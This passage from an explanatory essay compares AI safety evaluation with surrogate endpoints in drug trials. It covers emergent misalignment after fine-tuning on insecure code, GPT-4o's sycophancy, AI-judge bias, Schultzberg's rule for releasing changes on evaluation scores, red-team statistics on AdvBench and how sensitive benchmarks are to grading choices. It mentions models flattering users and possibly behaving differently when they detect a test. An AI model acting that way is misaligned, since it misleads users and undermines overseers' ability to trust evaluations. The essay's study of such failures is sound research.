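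AI models also differ from drugs in that their side effects are much easier to study. Researchers can ask a model the same question before and after training, as often as they like. They can also reverse some changes quickly. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code. How a sycophantic model affects its users is harder to study and still requires research on people.

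Researchers can even use Mukherjee and colleagues' formula to forecast a side effect, but they must first measure the behaviour on both subjects to estimate the slope. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone was also easy to measure in stored blood, but only after researchers thought to look for it.

### Testing for more behaviours

One answer is to test for many more behaviours. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. Romero and colleagues have published questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, narcissism and a tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge. They cite the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as a reason to consider propensities.

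Broader testing would have helped in all three cases. A few harmless questions revealed emergent misalignment, a sycophancy test would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem, and a separate audit exposed the weakness of training on cases that resemble the test. These tests are easy to repeat on every new model.

However, a list of tests covers only the effects on the list. Romero and colleagues' list includes agreeableness and conformity but not sycophancy, and probably nobody would have thought to test for goblins. Kutasov and colleagues likewise describe their broad audit as covering a "still finite set of failure modes". The tests can also be imprecise. When Romero and colleagues had an AI model judge which levels of a propensity each question distinguished, its answer exactly matched the intended range for only 30.5% of questions, though it was within one level for 83.2%. Even with a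 long list, a good result is less informative if the developer has trained the model on cases like those in the test.

Researchers can also look for any large internal change without choosing a behaviour in advance. Wang and colleagues compared features before and after fine-tuning without using their misalignment test, and the toxic persona was still among the 100 features, out of 2.1 million, that increased most. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the behavioural test still found 0% misaligned answers. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

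The approach resembles the later search for signs of torcetrapib's harm among patients' blood proteins. In both cases, researchers have to work out which of the many changes matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to expect. If Li and colleagues are right that different training data produce different internal changes, a warning sign found in one case may not appear in another.

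## Testing whether an AI score predicts the outcome it stands for

However many behaviours a developer tests for, researchers still need to check whether better scores lead to better outcomes. Drug researchers check this by measuring trial-level surrogacy, which requires data from many trials. The AI counterpart of a trial is a single change, such as a new model or a rewritten set of instructions. Researchers would need to measure how much each of many such changes affected both the score and the outcome.

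Companies with large online services come closest to having such data, because they make frequent changes and often try them on randomly chosen users first. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when a company could skip that live test and release a change based on its evaluation score. In the main example, an AI agent answers customers' questions, and an AI judge (a model that grades other models' answers) decides whether each sampled reply solves the customer's problem within company policy. The score is the share of replies that pass. The outcome is the share of problems that stay solved, meaning the customer does not need a human or get in touch again within seven days.

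### Four claims about a test

People can mean several things when they call a test valid, and each needs different evidence.

| What the claim is about | What it asserts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | The judge grades answers as people would | People's grades for the same answers |
| Whole models | The test ranks models as people would | People's preferences between the models |
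| Individual users | The score captures a change's whole effect on each user, as Prentice required of surrogates | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Changes | A change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome | Both effects for many past changes |

Developers usually check whether the judge agrees with people or whether the test ranks models sensibly. But to decide whether to release its next change, a company needs to know what happened after similar past changes.

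Schultzberg proves that a score can meet Prentice's condition without a change's effect on the score predicting its effect on the outcome. Suppose every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points, and the score fully accounts for each change's effect on users. If a higher score helps users after half of the changes and hurts them after the other half, the size of the rise does not predict whether the next change will help. Conversely, a change's average effect on the score can match its average effect on the outcome every time, even though the score measures individual users too noisily to meet Prentice's condition.

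### When to release, reject or test a change

Schultzberg's rule uses a new change's effect on the score to estimate the chance that the change will improve the outcome. The company releases the change if that chance is at least 90%, rejects it if the chance is at most 10%, and otherwise runs a live test.

In the example, past changes raised the score by an average of 0.5 percentage points and the outcome, the share of solved problems, by an average of 0.05 points. Each additional point on the score raises the predicted effect on the outcome by about 0.093 points. A change that raises the score by 2.94 points is 2.44 points above average, so its predicted effect is 0.05 + 2.44 × 0.093, or about 0.277 points. Actual effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.216 points, which puts zero 1.28 standard deviations below the prediction. If the effects are normally distributed,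 the change therefore has a 10% chance of lowering the outcome. The surrogate threshold effect for this test is 2.94 points, the smallest gain in the score that allows a release.

The table shows how the threshold depends on the strength of the relationship, measured as the share of the variation in outcome effects that the true score effects explain.

| Variation explained | Score gain needed for release | Changes released | Changes rejected | Changes sent to a live test |
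|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 60% | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with a score that explains 90% of the variation, the company would still need to run live tests on more than half of its changes, because most changes are small and the score is imprecise.

### Noise and mixed data

The relationship looks weaker in a company's records than it is, because both measurements contain error. In the example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the variation in the recorded effects is real. For the outcome, true variation and error are equal, so only 50% is real. If true score effects explain 60% of the variation in true outcome effects, the records will show:

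*0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24*

A team that saw 24% might abandon a useful test. Experiment results normally include a margin of error, so the team can subtract the estimated noise and recover a figure close to 60%, but this takes a lot of data. Schultzberg simulated companies that wanted at most 5% of the changes they released on scores alone to fail. With 100 past changes to learn from, one in five companies ended up with a rule that exceeded this limit, compared with about one in 17 when they had 400.

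The correction also assumes that the errors in the score and the outcome are unrelated. If a company calculates both from the same customer conversations, a run of easy customers will raise both. In one simulation, the estimate was 98% when the true value was 60%.

Mixing different kinds of change can create a misleading correlation between a score and an outcome. Suppose one kind raises both the score and the outcome by an average of 3 points, and another lowers both by an average of 3, but within each kind the two effects are unrelated. With the amount of variation that Schultzberg assumes, the score appears to explain 81% of the variation in the combined data, but it cannot help anyone choose between two changes of the same kind. Comparisons across very different AI models have this weakness. A large new model may beat a small old one on both the test and the outcome, even if the test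 cannot predict whether a modest update will help. Drug researchers have the same difficulty when they apply a surrogate validated in one class of drug to another.

### A judge that is less accurate on one version

An AI judge can make many mistakes and still compare two versions fairly if it is equally accurate on both. A judge that passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones shrinks every difference in the share of good replies to 85% of its true size, but doesn't change which version is ahead. If the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, the comparison is biased against the new version.

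| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 63% | 65% |
| Good replies that pass, as a share of all replies | 56.70% | 56.55% |
| Bad replies that pass, as a share of all replies | 1.85% | 1.75% |
| Score | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The new version is better by 2 points, but its score is lower by 0.25. Adding more test questions would make the score more precise without correcting this error. AI judges tend to favour their own writing, which is one known cause of such errors. A company can detect the problem by having people grade a sample of replies from both versions.

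*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a procedure built around this kind of check. A cheap judge grades every answer, and a more trusted grader also grades a small sample. Researchers use that sample to learn how to convert the judge's grades into trusted ones. For each new system, the trusted grader checks some of the answers, and Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200. If the converted grades are too high or too low on average, the researchers have to redo the conversion or stop reporting how good that system is.

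They tested this on 4,961 prompts and five systems, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 as the trusted grader. The conversion they learned on one system worked for three others. It failed for the fifth, which they had set up to give confusing, unhelpful answers, and overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conversion also ordered 94% of system pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the cheap judge's raw grades. The larger gain was in the error estimates, because the confidence intervals based on raw grades never contained the true value.

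Landesberg and Narayan's check would catch the kind of judge error in the table, but the "outcome" in their main experiment was a grade from GPT-5, so they validated one surrogate against another. If GPT-5 graded flattering answers as generously as the cheap judge did, a sycophantic model would pass. A company could use real outcomes instead of GPT-5's grades, but it would then have to collect some from every new system. Schultzberg's rule can be applied without any outcomes from the new change, but it assumes that the change resembles earlier ones.

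### Why released changes need random audits

Once a company starts releasing high-scoring changes without live tests, it measures outcomes only for changes with middling scores. If high scores later stop leading to better outcomes, for example because developers have learned what the judge scores highly, the remaining live tests would hardly show it. A drug regulator would have the same problem if it approved every drug with a large effect on the surrogate and required outcome trials only for the doubtful ones.

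Schultzberg simulated a company with 150 proposed changes in each period. At first, about 6% of the changes it released on scores alone failed to help, which was within the promised limit of 10%. Then the largest score gains stopped producing matching benefits, and the failure rate rose to 31%, or about six of the 19 changes released in each period. A statistical check on the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulations.

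The remedy is to run a live test on a random sample of these releases anyway. When the simulated company audited 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began. Failed releases after the breakdown fell from 59 to 23 per run. The sample has to be random because the releases that worry staff would not represent the others. Auditing 40% gives up much of the saving that made the score attractive, although most users can already have the change while the audit runs.

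### A trial on 183 headlines

Schultzberg also applied the method to real experiments by Upworthy, a media site that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the effect on the rating explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, even after the correction for noise. Under the fitted rule, a headline would have needed to gain 134 points, on a scale that ends at 100, to be released without a live test, so all 183 changes went to a live test.

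Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so imprecision does not explain the result. A clear headline may attract fewer clicks than one that holds something back. The result shows that the rule can screen out an unsuitable score. It is weak evidence about AI capability scores in general, because the test only changed headlines and the rating did not measure their appeal.

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used the same archive to study a bolder shortcut, replacing the readers with an AI model. The model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. Calibrating the responses with human data closed the gap, but that calibration may not hold for a new kind of change, and nobody can check whether it does without human outcomes. The shortcut is therefore least trustworthy for new kinds of change, where it would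 save the most.

### Harms too rare to count

Every Upworthy reader either clicked or didn't, so there were plenty of outcomes to check predictions against. There are almost none for catastrophes such as a biological attack aided by an AI model, and running a trial to produce them would be unethical. Developers instead send the model dangerous requests and count how often it gives a harmful answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much reassurance a test with no harmful answers should give.

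AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either one in 1,000 requests or one in 2,000. The chance that it gives no harmful answers on AdvBench is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower one, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should respond to that result by lowering their probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

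With 95% confidence, the clean result rules out a harmful-answer rate above about 1 in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would still produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

The last column of the table gives the number of prompts needed, if every answer is harmless, to divide by ten the odds that the true rate is the stated rate rather than half of it.

| Rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts find none | Prompts needed to bring that chance down to 5% | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
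|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur uses these figures to defend benchmarks as well as to criticise them. For a harm that occurs once in 100 requests, a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence of safety, stronger than the evidence of danger that one harmful answer would give when the harm is rare.

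The calculation assumes that prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar ones. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much information as about 274 independent prompts. The prompts must also resemble the requests people will make, because a clean result puts no limit on how the model responds to kinds of request that the benchmark leaves out.

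Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts, counting a hundred prompts that build on one another as a single attempt. Suppose a team's attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, which would otherwise take about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But if the attack also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. Testers therefore have to estimate both success rates, partly by trying the attack on a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur found that developers almost never report the result of such a trial.

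Even a precise rate of harmful answers would still be only a surrogate for the damage that people do with them.

### Scores that depend on the measuring method

To validate a score, researchers also need it to mean the same thing each time they measure it. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one AI judge 12 differently worded versions of its grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge graded six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Depending on the wording, it marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful.

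Most of the sensitivity came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 percentage points across wordings, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but those in the middle often swapped ranks. Zhang had no human grades for comparison, so could not determine which wording was most accurate.

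The choice of grading method matters even more when researchers compare different benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks and graded the responses by all five benchmarks' methods. For one set of prompts, 97% of responses were unsafe by the benchmark's own method and 12% by another's. Changing the method generally moved the results more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive because they had so few models. One model trained for finance moved across nine of the 13 places in the ranking.

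A model's score also depends on the question format and the software used to run the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran more than 60,000 graded tests on six models. In a smaller follow-up on five benchmarks, removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions raised scores by 19.6 percentage points on a sycophancy test and 4.8 on a bias test, but lowered them by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. Some of the difference may come from the grading, because open answers had to be graded differently. Software that split each task among several calls to a model lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average, but on a sycophancy test it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and advised against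 basing release decisions on that score.

A combined score can also hide what has changed. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, which averages several benchmarks. It has four sets of prompts that test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models pass 92% to 94% of the time on average, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The fourth, HarmBench, seems to measure several tendencies at once. Statistical models predicted its results better when they treated direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and copyright requests separately. A higher score could therefore mean that a model refuses more requests for copyrighted song lyrics but no more requests about weapons.

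Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. For example, two laboratory methods disagreed about how far anacetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol. To validate an AI score, researchers would have to keep the prompts, judge, instructions and surrounding software the same across all the changes they compare. But a test that stays the same for years is likely to become too easy, as three of the sets in HELM Safety already have.

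### Too few releases and no comparison group

Developers of leading models have far fewer changes to learn from than operators of a busy website. Even with ten comparable releases a year, a developer would need 20 years to collect the 200 changes in Schultzberg's example, and most of the early models would be obsolete by then. Many releases also change the model, its safeguards and its tools together, so they may not be comparable.

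A developer can give a new model to randomly chosen users and compare them with other users over a few weeks. But a cyberattack or a change in the job market also affects people who never used the model, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Substitutes for observed outcomes

When there are too few outcomes to validate a score, developers have to rely on other evidence about what a model will do. The four main kinds of such evidence all have close counterparts in medicine, so the three drugs give some idea of what each can detect. The nearest counterpart to an uplift trial is a short randomised trial that measures something closer to the outcome than the surrogate is.

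| Substitute | Torcetrapib | Rosiglitazone | Bevacizumab in breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release with monitoring | Could catch higher blood pressure, but probably not the extra deaths | Could catch swelling and some heart failure, but not a small rise in heart attacks | Could catch bleeding and bowel injuries, but not the lack of a survival gain |
| Short randomised trial | Could show that arteries did not improve, but not that more patients would die | Could catch fluid retention, but not settle the risk of heart attack | Could show slower tumour growth, but not whether patients lived longer |
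| Incident reports | Unlikely to reveal extra heart attacks among heart patients | Could draw attention to sudden swelling, but not to ordinary heart attacks | Could reveal unusual injuries, but not a missing benefit |
| Mechanistic understanding | Could reveal the effect on aldosterone, but not how many patients would die | Could predict fluid retention, but not the effect on heart attacks | Could predict high blood pressure, but not whether patients would live longer |

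Staged release works best for harms that are common, quick to appear and easy to reverse, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. The deaths torcetrapib caused would have been much harder to spot. Among the first 1,000 patients, about 12 would have died in a year and a half, compared with about 8 without the drug. Without a control group, doctors would have had no reason to think 12 was too many. Similarly, if 10,000 people use a model without a serious incident, the true rate of such incidents could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300 users. A developer also cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

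Uplift trials are the best of the four for measuring whether a model helps with a particular task, because their control group shows what people would have done without it. But they don't measure the final outcome, and they detect only what the researchers chose to measure. The largest biology trial was also too small to rule out either a large benefit from AI or no benefit. Kaur suggests calculating how far an uplift trial's result should shift someone's belief about a danger, as the calculation for clean prompts does, but leaves that for later work.

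Incident reports describe real outcomes, including ones that nobody thought to test for. A single well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible, even after any number of test prompts have produced no harm. But reports rarely show how many people used the model without trouble, or what would have happened without it. They are most informative when the harm is unusual and follows soon after use. They can also mislead about benefits, as when many patients and families told the FDA how well bevacizumab had worked. The first report of a catastrophe would come too late, although reports of failed attempts might give some warning.

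Mechanistic understanding is the only one of these that could warn of a catastrophe before anyone has tried to cause one. It can also show whether a side effect is likely to return in the next model, as the mouse experiments showed that fluid retention was likely with other drugs that act on rosiglitazone's receptor. But knowing a mechanism seldom reveals how large its effect will be. Blocking VEGF lengthened life in colorectal cancer but was not shown to do so in breast cancer, and researchers still cannot fully explain why more patients died on torcetrapib. A plausible mechanism can also be wrong, as it probably was when Pfizer expected higher HDL cholesterol to protect arteries. Knowledge of an AI model's internals is likely to be most useful for deciding what an uplift trial or a staged release should measure.
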